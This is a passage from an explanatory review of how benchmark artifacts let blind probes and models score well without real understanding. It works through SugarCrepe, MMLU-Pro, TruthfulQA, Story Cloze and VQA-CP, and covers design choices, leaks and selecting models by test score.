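Training on captions with "not" raised accuracy by 38 points on other captions with "not", but by little more than a point at most on captions made with other rules. The model had presumably learned to reject any caption containing the word, which doesn't help with other rules. Training on captions with replaced words helped with every rule, perhaps because all the rules produce odd sentences. A probe trained on data from one rule may therefore detect none of the patterns in a test built with another, or most of them, and a designer can only find out by trying it.

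These models could see the images, so some of the improvement may be real understanding, and the table doesn't isolate shortcuts as a blind probe would. Hsieh and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the rules' side effects, because the same models improved by less than 10 points on the new benchmark they built to avoid those effects.

### What happened to SugarCrepe

For that benchmark, SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write the altered captions and asked it for fluent, sensible sentences. They then checked by hand that each altered caption was false of its image. Finally, they balanced what was left. For each pair of captions and each of the two text-only models M, they computed

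g = M(correct caption) − M(altered caption)

and sorted the pairs into a grid by their two values of g. Each cell has an opposite cell, where both values have the same size but the other sign. If 300 pairs fell in one cell and 100 in its opposite, they kept 100 from each. A high rating then favored the altered caption as often as the correct one, and both text-only models dropped to between 49% and 50%.

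The balancing works only against the models Hsieh and colleagues used for it. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues tried other text-only models on SugarCrepe in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025). The table gives percentage accuracy on captions with an added object and the average across the benchmark's seven types of alteration.

| Model | Object added | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used in the balancing | 46.2 | 52.7 |
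| Related text model (MRPC version) | 88.5 | 67.8 |
| Related text model (QQP version) | 96.6 | 68.5 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97.2 | 79.5 |
| CLIP, with the image | 77.2 | 72.9 |

One clue is length, since the shorter caption is usually right when the wrong one was made by adding an object. Comparing the captions' total log-probabilities under a language model tends to favor the shorter one, because each additional word lowers the total. LLaMA2-13B scored 92.0% this way on captions with an added object. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the total by caption length, it scored 16.3%. Always choosing the caption that the model finds less likely per word would therefore score 83.7%, so likelihood per word is also a strong clue.

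Their best blind model, a caption generator that they fine-tuned on COCO captions and tested without images, averaged 82.4%. The CLIP model in the table is small, but the best of the 17 that Hsieh and colleagues tested averages 81.9% by their figures, so on average the blind model did as well as any of them. The results differed greatly between tasks, though. The image clearly matters when the alteration replaces one object with another, since the blind model scored 71.6% on that task and even the small CLIP model scored 90.9%.

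The blind generator had never trained on a SugarCrepe question. It had learned from the web and from COCO how real captions read. SugarCrepe's correct captions also come from COCO, and fine-tuning on COCO raised the generator's average from 79.0% to 82.4%. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that methods that train on COCO may pick up knowledge of this test for the same reason. A model can therefore exploit this pattern without training on the test, even if it has seen only correct captions.

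A later version, SugarCrepe++, adds a second correct caption in different words, and the model has to rate both above the altered one. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* considers this harder because differences in wording alone no longer determine the answer. Some of the added difficulty comes from a lower chance rate, since random ratings would succeed a third of the time instead of half.

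Udandarao and colleagues attribute the problem to the captions' different sources. People wrote the correct captions and a program or language model generated the altered ones, so any consistent difference between the two sets can reveal which caption is correct. The researchers recommend taking both kinds of caption from the same source.

### Options written by language models

Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness when a person writes the right answer and a language model writes the distractors. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this by training the language model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

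How well any such probe can do depends on how different right and wrong options look. One measure of this is the total variation distance. If P(z) is the share of right options with some property z and Q(z) the share of wrong ones, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

summed over all values of z. A classifier that sees a single option, equally likely to be right or wrong, can be correct at most ½ + ½TV of the time. Suppose 60% of right options are long, but only 20% of wrong ones. Then TV is 0.4, and calling every long option right and every short one wrong is correct 70% of the time. A real probe may miss some of the differences, which is why Chandak and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds.

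The table shows their results. The last column estimates the share of questions that can be answered from the options alone, using the same rough correction for guessing as for SNLI earlier. The correction assumes that the replica of MMLU has four options per question, like the original.

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only probe | Settled by the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
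| Replica of MMLU | 25% | 61% | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU consists of questions from human examinations. Its replica comes from YourBench, which uses a language model to write the questions and all the options from a document. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four because GPT-4 Turbo wrote more distractors. SuperGPQA expands GPQA, an expert-written test, with help from language models.

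Chandak and colleagues conclude that machine-written options seem to make choices-only shortcuts worse. The best support for this is the comparison between MMLU and its replica, though their questions differ as well as their options. For MMLU-Pro, a simple calculation suggests how this could happen. If the probe could recognize all six added distractors and guessed at random among the other four options, it would score 25%. If it instead did as well on those four as the other probe did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the actual 41%. The match could be a coincidence, which one could check by counting how often the probe's wrong answers are machine-written.

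Some cues are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question about cells, the right option lists many more components than the others. In another, about the entropy of a gas, nine options end in "J/K" and the right one is "0". A model won't necessarily use such a cue. When Chandak and colleagues gave Gemma3-27B the entropy question with all ten options, it calculated 2.88 J/K and wrongly chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

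Untrained or weak models also mostly fail to detect the cues. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options before training and 41% after. DeBERTa, an older model with roughly 500 million parameters, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU but learned nothing on MMLU-Pro or SuperGPQA, apparently because it couldn't handle ten options. An audit of MMLU-Pro that used only DeBERTa might therefore have missed the cues.

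### Which of these probes trained within the test

Chandak and colleagues trained on a benchmark's training split where one was available. Otherwise they split the test set in half at random, trained on one half and tested on the other. Only the second method is a within-test probe, and they don't list which method they used for each benchmark. Their scores show that right and wrong options differ, but not whether the differences are specific to the test.

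How the data was split matters particularly for MMMU-Pro, because the researchers pooled the benchmark's standard and vision subsets. If the vision subset shows the same questions as images of text, a random split would often put one copy of a question in training and the other in the scored half. A probe that memorized the answers would then be right on about half of the scored questions and 10% of the rest, for a total of 55%. The actual score was 51%, so duplicates could account for much of the result unless the researchers used separate training data or kept the copies together. Grouped folds, which keep both copies of a question on the same side of the split, would rule out this explanation.

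MMLU-Pro, which includes distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo, would be a good place to look for a test-set-specific shortcut. An audit using a probe trained on ordinary MMLU questions might miss whatever makes these distractors recognizable, because the probe's training data would contain none of them, even though the two tests cover similar material. A probe trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself would have thousands of them in its training data.

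Even then, the pattern would be specific to the test set only in comparison with MMLU. If a designer had GPT-4 Turbo write distractors for new questions with the same instructions, the new data would probably contain the same pattern. Distractors written by another language model might also contain it. In natural language inference, classifiers trained on hypotheses written by one model worked well on hypotheses written by other models.

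### One wording for many questions

Templates also cause a problem unrelated to blind guessing. If every question has the same wording, any effect of that wording on the model's answers appears in all of them. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) studied this in tests of whether language models treat men and women differently. They reworded the templates from earlier tests but kept the meaning and the words in the slots. For example, "The situation makes her feel angry" would become "She is feeling angry due to the situation."

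The model was RoBERTa, which is small and old by current standards. In one experiment, it rated how positive sentences were, and a statistical test determined whether its ratings differed between sentences about men and women. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. A significant difference in favor of men disappeared with nine of them, appeared with three, and reversed direction with one.

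In another test, Seshadri and colleagues had RoBERTa fill in a blank and measured the share of positive traits that it associated more with men than with women. The share was 21.7% when the template used "is", 66.5% with "was" and 6.1% with "can be described as", so a researcher who chose "was" would have reported the opposite bias from one who chose "is".

The test based on natural language inference had about two million examples, all from a single template, and RoBERTa should have answered "neutral" to all of them. The bias measure, the share of neutral answers for women minus the share for men, was −0.114 with the original wording and +0.175 after the sentences were changed from active to passive. The paper describes the average effect of rewording as a 75% reduction in this measure, from −0.114 to 0.028, and an 81% reduction in a related measure, from −0.037 to 0.007. Both averages changed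 sign, so these percentages understate how much the result depended on the wording.

Adding more examples doesn't solve this. Suppose a test uses T wordings and n questions in total, spread evenly among the wordings. If σ_w is the standard deviation of the effect of wording and σ_q that of the remaining differences between questions, the variance of the average is

Var(average) = σ_w²/T + σ_q²/n

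With two million examples, the second term is almost zero, but with one template the first keeps its full size, so only more wordings would make the result more reliable. Seshadri and colleagues put the standard deviation between wordings at 0.171 for this measure, which is larger than the original bias.

More varied templates can also make questions harder for a blind probe, but only if the variation changes the answer. VSI-Bench's relative-distance questions always ask which object is nearest, and *ReVSI* added questions that ask which is farthest. An object that is often nearest will probably seldom be farthest, so a probe has to learn the two cases separately, with fewer examples of each. Rewording the object-size question would not make it harder, because a dishwasher measures about 90 cm whatever the wording.

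## Patterns created by human writing, checking and selection

People who review a benchmark's questions discard those that look wrong or unclear. If they discard more questions with one answer than with another, the questions they keep can contain a pattern that the original pool did not.

Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions about videos of rooms. Its writers draft 200 about whether there is a power socket, and the answer to half of them is "yes". A reviewer can confirm a "yes" by spotting one socket, but has to check every wall to confirm a "no", and may discard the question instead. If reviewers keep 90% of the "yes" questions and 60% of the "no" questions, 90 and 60 remain, so "yes" is now right 60% of the time. A within-test probe learns to answer "yes" and scores 60% on these questions, but a blind probe trained on the unreviewed pool can't learn this bias, because that pool has 100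 of each answer.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, analyze this kind of bias. In their model, the answers to questions containing some word start out evenly split, and whoever collects the data rejects a "no" question with probability r. All of the "yes" half survives, but only a fraction 1 − r of the other half, so

share of "yes" = ½ / [½ + ½(1 − r)] = 1/(2 − r)

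The share depends only on the ratio of the two keeping rates. In the socket example this ratio is 60/90, so r is 1/3 and the share is 0.6. The formula also applies to a writer who thinks of questions and drops some before writing them down. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the resulting data look much the same, not that people work this way.

If the pool is already uneven, review can strengthen, cancel or reverse a pattern. The table uses the same keeping rates and assumes both probes have plenty of training data.

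| "Yes" in the pool | "Yes" after review | Probe trained on the pool | Within-test probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

In the second row, the probe trained on the pool learns to answer "no" and does worse than guessing on the reviewed test.

Accidental imbalances shrink as a test grows, but this one stays at 60% however many socket questions the designers add, and only becomes easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use the z-score calculated earlier for books and bookcases, with a strict threshold because they check 28,000 words at once. With two possible answers, a word that appears with one of them 60% of the time would have to occur a little over 600 times to pass that threshold.

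On SNLI, they found many weak but statistically clear patterns, even for words as ordinary as "for" and "to". To test whether models learn these patterns, they gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time. The 50 words most strongly tied to entailment raised the model's probability for that label by 14.7 percentage points more than the 50 least tied to it. They acknowledge that a single word is an odd input, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

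Adding reviewers reduces the imbalance only if their preferences differ. If a second reviewer had the opposite habit and each handled half of the socket questions, together they would keep 75 questions with each answer. If both followed the same guideline about unclear videos, the imbalance would remain.

Review creates a test-set-specific shortcut only if the training data aren't reviewed too. If the same reviewers check both splits, any imbalance they introduce is a shared bias. Gardner and colleagues suggest that designers who edit existing text might use different processes for training and test data, so that a model can't use shortcuts from the training data on the test data. This is sensible for testing models, but it makes a separate-data probe less informative about the test.

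### Story endings without a counterpart in training

People wrote and checked the evaluation data for the Story Cloze Test differently from the training data. A model reads the first four sentences of a short story and chooses between two endings. In one story, a woman who is unhappy in her job sets up an interview elsewhere. In the right ending, she gets the new job at a higher salary. In the wrong one, she no longer has any reason to change jobs.

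The training data are five-sentence stories, about 100,000 in the extended release, each written entirely by one crowd worker. For the development and test sets, the designers showed workers the first four sentences of other stories and asked for one right and one wrong ending. More workers then rated the results, and the designers kept only stories rated coherent with the right ending and neutral with the wrong one. This left 1,871 stories in each set.

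To try to prevent shortcuts, the designers had the same person write both endings of a pair, so differences between authors couldn't reveal the answer. They also tested nine baselines, all of which scored close to chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, found a pattern in the story endings alone. They trained a logistic regression classifier on endings from the development set, using their length, short word sequences and four-character sequences. It labeled 64.5% of individual test endings correctly. Given both endings of a story but not the story itself, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, only 2.3 points below the best published system.

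The workers evidently wrote wrong endings differently from right ones. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", while right ones had more exclamation marks. Wrong endings were also slightly shorter, averaging 8.47 words to 8.75. None of these differences is large, but the classifier could combine many of them.

The training stories contain no wrong endings, so a probe can't learn from them to tell right endings from wrong ones. Swapping endings between stories would supply wrong ones, but each ending would then be right for one story and wrong for another, so a probe that saw only the endings would stay at chance.

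A model that had learned how the training stories' original endings read might still favor right endings, because the original endings resemble right ones more than wrong ones. A classifier could tell original endings from right ones 68.5% of the time and from wrong ones 75.6% of the time.

In practice, the hint seems to have been weak. Schwartz and colleagues trained a language model on the 100,000 stories and chose the ending to which it assigned the higher probability after the first four sentences. This was right only 55% of the time. Dividing each ending's probability by its probability without the story raised the score to 67.7%. The improvement suggests that how ordinary an ending sounded by itself was a poor guide to whether it was right.

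The development set did reveal the pattern, because its endings came from the same process as the test set's. A blind probe can therefore succeed or fail on the same benchmark depending on which non-test split its designer trains it on.

### What the revised stories changed

*Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018) collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting less distinctive endings. In the first, workers wrote a right and a wrong ending as before, but were told to keep them similar in length, subject and tone. In the second, the story's own last sentence served as the right ending, and another worker created the wrong one by altering that sentence until the story stopped making sense. The worker couldn't change the length by more than three words or simply insert "not".

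The new instructions alone changed little. An endings-only classifier scored 71.5% on the original test, 70.9% with the first method and 69.5% with the second. Sharma and colleagues preferred the second and had three workers check each story with each ending. They kept a story only if all three agreed on both versions. On the resulting test of 1,571 stories, the classifier scored 64.4%.

So 5.1 points of the 7.1-point fall from the original test came after the writing. Checking seems to have weakened the pattern here, as in the first row of the socket table, possibly because the endings that were easiest to spot were also careless, and the checkers rejected them.

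However, Sharma and colleagues don't specify which endings the classifier trained on for these later scores. If it trained on the old development set, some of the fall may only mean that the new wrong endings have different patterns. Workers wrote the new endings by altering a finished sentence instead of making up a wrong ending, which may have left different patterns. A classifier trained on the new development set would settle this. In either case, 64.4% is far above chance, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that hidden patterns remain.

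The best system on the original test fell much further, from 77.6% to 60.8%. Although it uses the story, it scored 3.6 points lower on the new test than the classifier that doesn't. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it had relied on the biases in the old endings. The size of the fall supports this, although the new stories could also be harder in other ways. A simple baseline that compares word meanings rose from 53.9% to 59.4%, so the new test wasn't harder for every system.

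With the second method, the right endings also came from the same source as the training stories. In both, the ending is the last sentence of a story that one person wrote in full. A model trained on those stories might therefore recognize an unaltered ending by its style, much as models familiar with COCO captions could recognize the correct captions in SugarCrepe.

### TruthfulQA's odd one out

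The shortcut in TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, came from reusing answers for a new purpose. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote all 817 questions and several true and false reference answers to each. They originally wanted models to answer in their own words and a person or program to compare those answers with the references. They included close variants to cover the ways a model might phrase an answer. For example, the true answers about Walt Disney's body say that it was interred in a particular cemetery, in Glendale, in California and in the U.S.

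In one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, each question has one true answer and usually four or five false ones, many of which repeat each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, shows how a test-taker can exploit this repetition. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Three options mention drugs in slightly different words, and the fourth mentions the loss of childhood innocence. Two options that mean the same thing can't both be the only right answer, so a test-taker can pick the fourth without reading the question.

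Turner worked through 256 questions by hand. Always choosing the odd one out was right 73% of the time, compared with 22.4% for guessing. Also eliminating any option that implies another would in theory raise accuracy to 79.6%, which he considers a slight overestimate because of a labeling error. A program that used a language model to apply both rules, without showing it the questions, reached 66.6%.

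This shortcut differs from the style of a wrong story ending because it lies in how the options of a single question relate to each other. A model can find it without training on other questions, so a zero-shot choices-only test could expose it, but only if the model sees the options together. Lin and colleagues originally computed the probability of each answer separately, so a model couldn't compare them. Later users put all the options in one prompt, which made the shortcut available even though the questions hadn't changed.

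Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, so neither can be the odd one out. They selected the false answers by hand and matched them to the true ones in format and length where they could.

They also argued that earlier results were probably valid, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original set, and models that exploited the extra options would be expected to score lower. This is reasonable evidence against heavy use of the shortcut, but it can't exclude moderate use, because guessing is also easier with two options. On questions whose answers it doesn't know, a model would get 50% right by guessing between two options. With the original options, it would get 22.4% right by guessing and 73% by picking the odd one out. A model that picked the odd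 one out on half of these questions and guessed on the rest would get only about 48% right, so it would still score higher with two options.

### What the 83% measures

Chandak and colleagues trained their choices-only probe on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, and it scored 83%. Lin and colleagues released no training split for the benchmark, so by Chandak and colleagues' stated rule the probe was a within-test probe.

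However, hiding the question removes less information here than in most tests, because many of the answers are full sentences that reveal what the question was. Someone choosing between the claims that Walt Disney's body was cremated and that it is frozen under a theme park ride can answer from general knowledge. The probe was a language model, so some of its 83% may come from knowing the facts.

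*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) classified answers using a logistic regression with no factual knowledge. Its only inputs were six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. In five-fold cross-validation, with both answers to a question kept in the same fold, the regression classified 68.9% of individual answers correctly.

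The area under its ROC curve was 0.715, meaning it had a 71.5% chance of rating a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. This measure is closer to the task of Chandak and colleagues' probe. By this rough comparison, these features account for about 21 of the probe's 33 points above chance. The rest could come from knowledge or subtler differences in style. The six features certainly miss some cues, since they give an area of only 0.591 on SNLI, where hypothesis-only classifiers do very well.

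Most of the signal that the classifier uses to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA comes from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Removing the classifier's two negation features lowers its area under the curve (AUC) from 0.715 to 0.592.

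This pattern probably arises because the questions are about misconceptions. Many misconceptions are beliefs that something happens or works, such as that a broken mirror brings bad luck, so the truthful answer is that it doesn't. Evans and colleagues matched the two answers in length and format, but this doesn't remove that difference.

Namjoo and colleagues concede that "no" is often an appropriate answer to such questions. Gardner and colleagues take a stricter view of tests of language understanding, holding that no single word should carry information about the answer. On TruthfulQA, a model could score well by denying whatever sounds surprising, but it would then also deny surprising things that are true.

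Namjoo and colleagues tested this with 131 new pairs of true and false answers about similar misconceptions. The true answer was a plain positive statement, and the false one had the negation, hedging and greater length typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. They trained a simple classifier on TruthfulQA's answers for each of nine language models, using the model's internal representations. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing on the new pairs, and the one based on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time. The style these five had learned from TruthfulQA's true answers misled them. A language model that answers TruthfulQA without training on it may not depend on style in the same way.

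A second set of 131 pairs was used to test whether the cues also occur elsewhere. A language model wrote these answers to factual questions on neutral subjects and was told not to shape their style. The six-feature classifier trained on TruthfulQA chose correctly 59.5% of the time, only about two standard errors above chance. This is weak evidence that other text shares some of the pattern. Most of the pattern seems specific to TruthfulQA or to similar tests of misconceptions.

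### A filter aimed at one model

Lin and colleagues also selected questions by testing their drafts on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model.

Each model's score on the filtered questions can be calculated from its reported scores on all the questions and on the unfiltered ones. The table gives average truthfulness ratings in percent.

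| Model | Filtered | Unfiltered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, prompt used for filtering | 14.4 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3 175B, no prompt | 24.0 | 31.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt asking for truthful answers | 57.8 | 59.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 21.7 | 25.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 350M | 28.8 | 37.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 23.8 | 28.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 28.9 | 29.8 | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 39.6 | 37.5 | −2.1 |

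Filtering lowered the target model's score by 14 points, the largest drop in the table, and most of that drop disappeared when the same model received a different prompt. The smallest GPT-3's nine-point drop suggests that the filtered questions may be somewhat harder in general, but much of the effect is specific to the model and prompt that Lin and colleagues used to select them.

This is a selection bias, not a shortcut. It lowers one model's score but gives a blind model no clue to the answers, so a blind probe wouldn't reveal it. It can still affect conclusions. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful, and on the full test the largest GPT-3 scored 20.9%, below the 6.7B version's 23.6%. On the unfiltered questions, the largest scored higher, at 28.4% compared with 25.8%. That difference is small enough to be chance, and both models still score well below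 the smallest GPT-3, so the broader trend holds.

The same filter may also have strengthened a shortcut. If GPT-3 tended to accept whatever a question suggested, it would have been right more often when the truthful answer was "yes". Dropping the questions it got right would then leave a larger share whose truthful answer is a denial.

Namjoo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they pruned the two-option version to weaken its surface patterns, they removed 44% of the filtered pairs and 35% of the unfiltered ones. If the pairs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 80 tries. But they are not independent, because the algorithm chooses each removal based on earlier ones, and a removal rate is not a blind score. Comparing the six-feature classifier's accuracy on the two groups would be a more direct check.

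Nobody can now generate new questions with the same filter, because the version of GPT-3 it used is no longer available. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) therefore had to leave out the filtered questions when it wrote new ones meant to be equivalent to TruthfulQA's. A designer who wanted in-distribution data for the 437 filtered questions would have the same problem.

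## How a model that never saw the test answers could still profit

A within-test probe trains on the test's own answers, so it can learn a pattern that exists only in the test, such as "lamp" being the usual answer to questions about desks. A model under evaluation has normally seen none of those answers, so nothing leads it to favor "lamp". The strongest objection to looking for test-set-specific shortcuts is that a pattern no model can learn can't inflate any model's score. Brown and colleagues concede the premise, calling TsT a stress test for designers because the probe trains on answers that "a model under evaluation never sees".

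A model can learn shared biases from ordinary training data, so it doesn't need to see the test answers to exploit them. To exploit test-set-specific shortcuts, it generally needs some information about the test. Developers may know how the test was designed, its answers may leak into the training data, or developers may keep whichever version of the model scores best. Some cues may also be so obvious that a model follows them without having learned anything from the test.

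### Knowing the test's design

VQA-CP, the version of the VQA data whose answer patterns differ between training and test, shows how useful it can be to know a benchmark's design. To build it, researchers sorted questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped them by type and answer, and randomly assigned each group to training or test. They wanted to penalize models that answer from a question's wording. But if most "yes" answers to one type of question are in the training data, most "no" answers must be in the test. So answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare for that type in the test, and vice versa.

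Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, wrote a program that uses only this fact. It ignores the image and reads just enough of the question to identify its type t. If H(t, a) is the number of times answer a occurs with that type in training, the program draws its answer at random with probability

P(a | t) = [1/H(t, a)] / Σ_b [1/H(t, b)]

For a type with 900 "yes" answers and 100 "no" answers in training, it answers "no" 90% of the time. The table compares its accuracy with that of other methods, in percent. The last column is for questions held out from the training data, where the answers are not reversed.

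| Method | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test | Yes/no, held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 70.1 |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 55.4 |
| Standard trained model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 79.5 |
| Same model, its top answer forbidden | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 44.1 |
| Learned-Mixin, a published method | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 | – |

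The random program beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Many of those methods train a second model to answer from the question alone, then discourage the main model from agreeing with it, which also favors answers that were rare in training. Learned-Mixin is 30 points ahead of the standard model on yes/no questions, but less than two points ahead on the "other" questions, where the reversal helps little. This comparison is rough because the methods start from different base models, but Teney and colleagues found the same concentration of gains across much of the literature.

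In the earlier 300-question example, the probe trained on separate data gave wrong answers because of a reversed cue. A developer who knew about the reversal could flip the probe's answers on the questions with that cue and score 80% on them without seeing any test answers.

The reversal in VQA-CP was deliberate, and the procedure was published. Developers can also build an assumption about a test into a method without noticing. *Cambrian-S* (2025) introduced both a video model of that name and VSI-Super, a benchmark of spatial understanding in very long videos. One of its tasks is to count the different objects of one kind, such as chairs, in a video that passes through several rooms. The Cambrian-S method for this task tries to predict each frame and treats a large error as the start of a new scene. It counts the chairs in each scene separately and adds the counts. The total is right only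 if the video never returns to a room, which is true throughout the benchmark.

Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) removed this regularity in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* by joining each ten-minute video to copies of itself. The number of different chairs stayed the same, but Cambrian-S counted them again each time the video repeated. Its score fell from 42.0% to 3.6% with two extra copies and to 0% with five. Its score on ordinary benchmark videos of the same length did not collapse, so length alone can't explain the fall.

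The scoring rule makes the failure look more complete than it is. The task uses VSI-Bench's partial-credit scoring, which gives nothing to an answer that is off by 50% or more. A method that counted the objects in every room perfectly but couldn't recognize a room it had already visited would double its total after one repeat, and its score would drop from 100% to 0%. The experiment shows that Cambrian-S depends on rooms never recurring, but leaves open whether it can count chairs.

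VSI-Super's other task tests recall. The designers insert an object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a video lasting ten minutes to four hours. The model must choose which of four options lists the four places in the right order. Udandarao and colleagues wrote a simple program for this task called NoSense. It takes one frame per second and uses SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase, to find the four frames that best match "teddy bear". It then picks the option whose places best match those frames in order. NoSense scored 98.3% on ten-minute videos and about 95% on the longest ones, while Cambrian-S scored 45.0% on ten-minute videos. NoSense needs no training on the benchmark, but it relies on there being exactly four insertions.

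The Cambrian-S team replied, in an appendix to the critique, that NoSense is like using a search function in a test of whether someone can remember a long document. They had intended the model to watch the video without knowing the question, and conceded that their paper hadn't made this clear. This is a fair point about the task's purpose, but Udandarao and colleagues note that Cambrian-S's own method also uses the question to retrieve frames. Withholding the question until the end might not be enough. A program could store a compact description of each of the 14,400 frames it samples from a four-hour video and search those descriptions afterwards, so the rules would also have to limit memory.

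All five researchers who proposed TsT also worked on *Cambrian-S*, so knowing about shortcuts in text evidently didn't prevent shortcuts of another kind. A text-only probe would miss both of these shortcuts, because they depend on how the designers assembled the videos. *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (2026) introduces a later benchmark, VSI-Super-Wild, which tests, among other things, whether models recognize the same place from different viewpoints. Current models do poorly on that test, but this doesn't rule out a shortcut, since models also did poorly on the recall task until NoSense exploited one.

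### Leaked questions and lookalike data

Developers often can't be sure that a model has never seen a public benchmark's answers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and used a language model to judge whether each question appeared there. It found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, 45% of those in MMLU and almost none of those in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The automated search agreed with human searchers 71% of the time and mostly erred by missing questions that were online, so the true shares are probably higher. However, a question can be online without being in a model's training data.

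Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the others. Leaks could explain the gap, but easier questions may also be more likely to end up on study sites. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the questions found online. On TruthfulQA, for example, they scored 76% on those questions and 78% on the rest. So either leaks have little effect on most of these scores, or a web search doesn't reliably show what a model has trained on.

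A leak can also help a model on questions that did not leak. If half of a test's questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model is much like a within-test probe when it answers the other half. It could learn that "lamp" is usually right and use this on desk questions it has never seen. One could test for this on the questions that are not online by comparing models' accuracy where a test-set-specific cue points to the right answer with their accuracy where it points to a wrong one. *BenchMarker* compares only leaked and unleaked questions, so its results can't show whether this happens.

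Training on VSI-Train-10k, a dataset that resembles VSI-Bench, raised a model's blind score on the benchmark (its score without visual input) by 18.8 points, but such data can't teach a pattern that only the test contains.

Data that resemble a test only in format may help much less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples from MMLU's training split, then tested them on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of weapons-related biology knowledge. Each model gained only about two points. However, the version of the test used left out the questions that were easiest to guess from the options, and both models had seen many multiple-choice questions before. The experiment therefore can't show how much this kind of training would help a model exploit the original test.

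### Choosing models by their test scores

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the best one. If they judge by the test score, each choice passes on a little information about the answers.

Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions ask whether something is to the left or right of a piano, and "left" is correct for 15 of them. Two otherwise identical versions of a model can't tell which side is correct, so one always guesses "left" and the other always guesses "right". The first scores one percentage point higher on the whole test. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version benefits from the piano pattern without seeing any answers or knowing that the pattern exists.

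Noise would often hide a difference this small. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 points. If a developer tried 20 equally good versions whose errors were independent, the best would score about three points above its true accuracy by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Choosing one of 20 versions also conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, while an answer key for 1,000 two-option questions can contain 1,000 bits. Selection can therefore pick up one or two patterns that affect many questions, but not hundreds of small ones.

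VQA-CP has one such large pattern, and Teney and colleagues show how selection can exploit it. They trained a model on extra copies of each question paired with random images, and added a penalty with weight λ for giving the correct answer to these copies. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| λ | Test, overall | Test, yes/no | Test, other | Held-out training data, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
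| None (standard model) | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| 12 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

A developer who chooses by overall test score will pick λ = 12, which beats the best published score of 52.0%. But the model with λ = 5 does better on the "other" questions and on data like its training set. The smaller penalty may have produced a real improvement, while most of the gain from λ = 12 comes from the reversed answers.

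VQA-CP has no official validation set, and almost all the methods that Teney and colleagues reviewed were tuned on the test set. Some teams instead tuned on questions held out from the training set and reported that this worked well enough. The usual check for side effects, which was to retrain and test the model on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are more evenly balanced, understated the loss in performance. With λ = 12, the loss relative to the standard model is only 2.7 points on VQA v2 but 10.5 points on held-out VQA-CP training questions.

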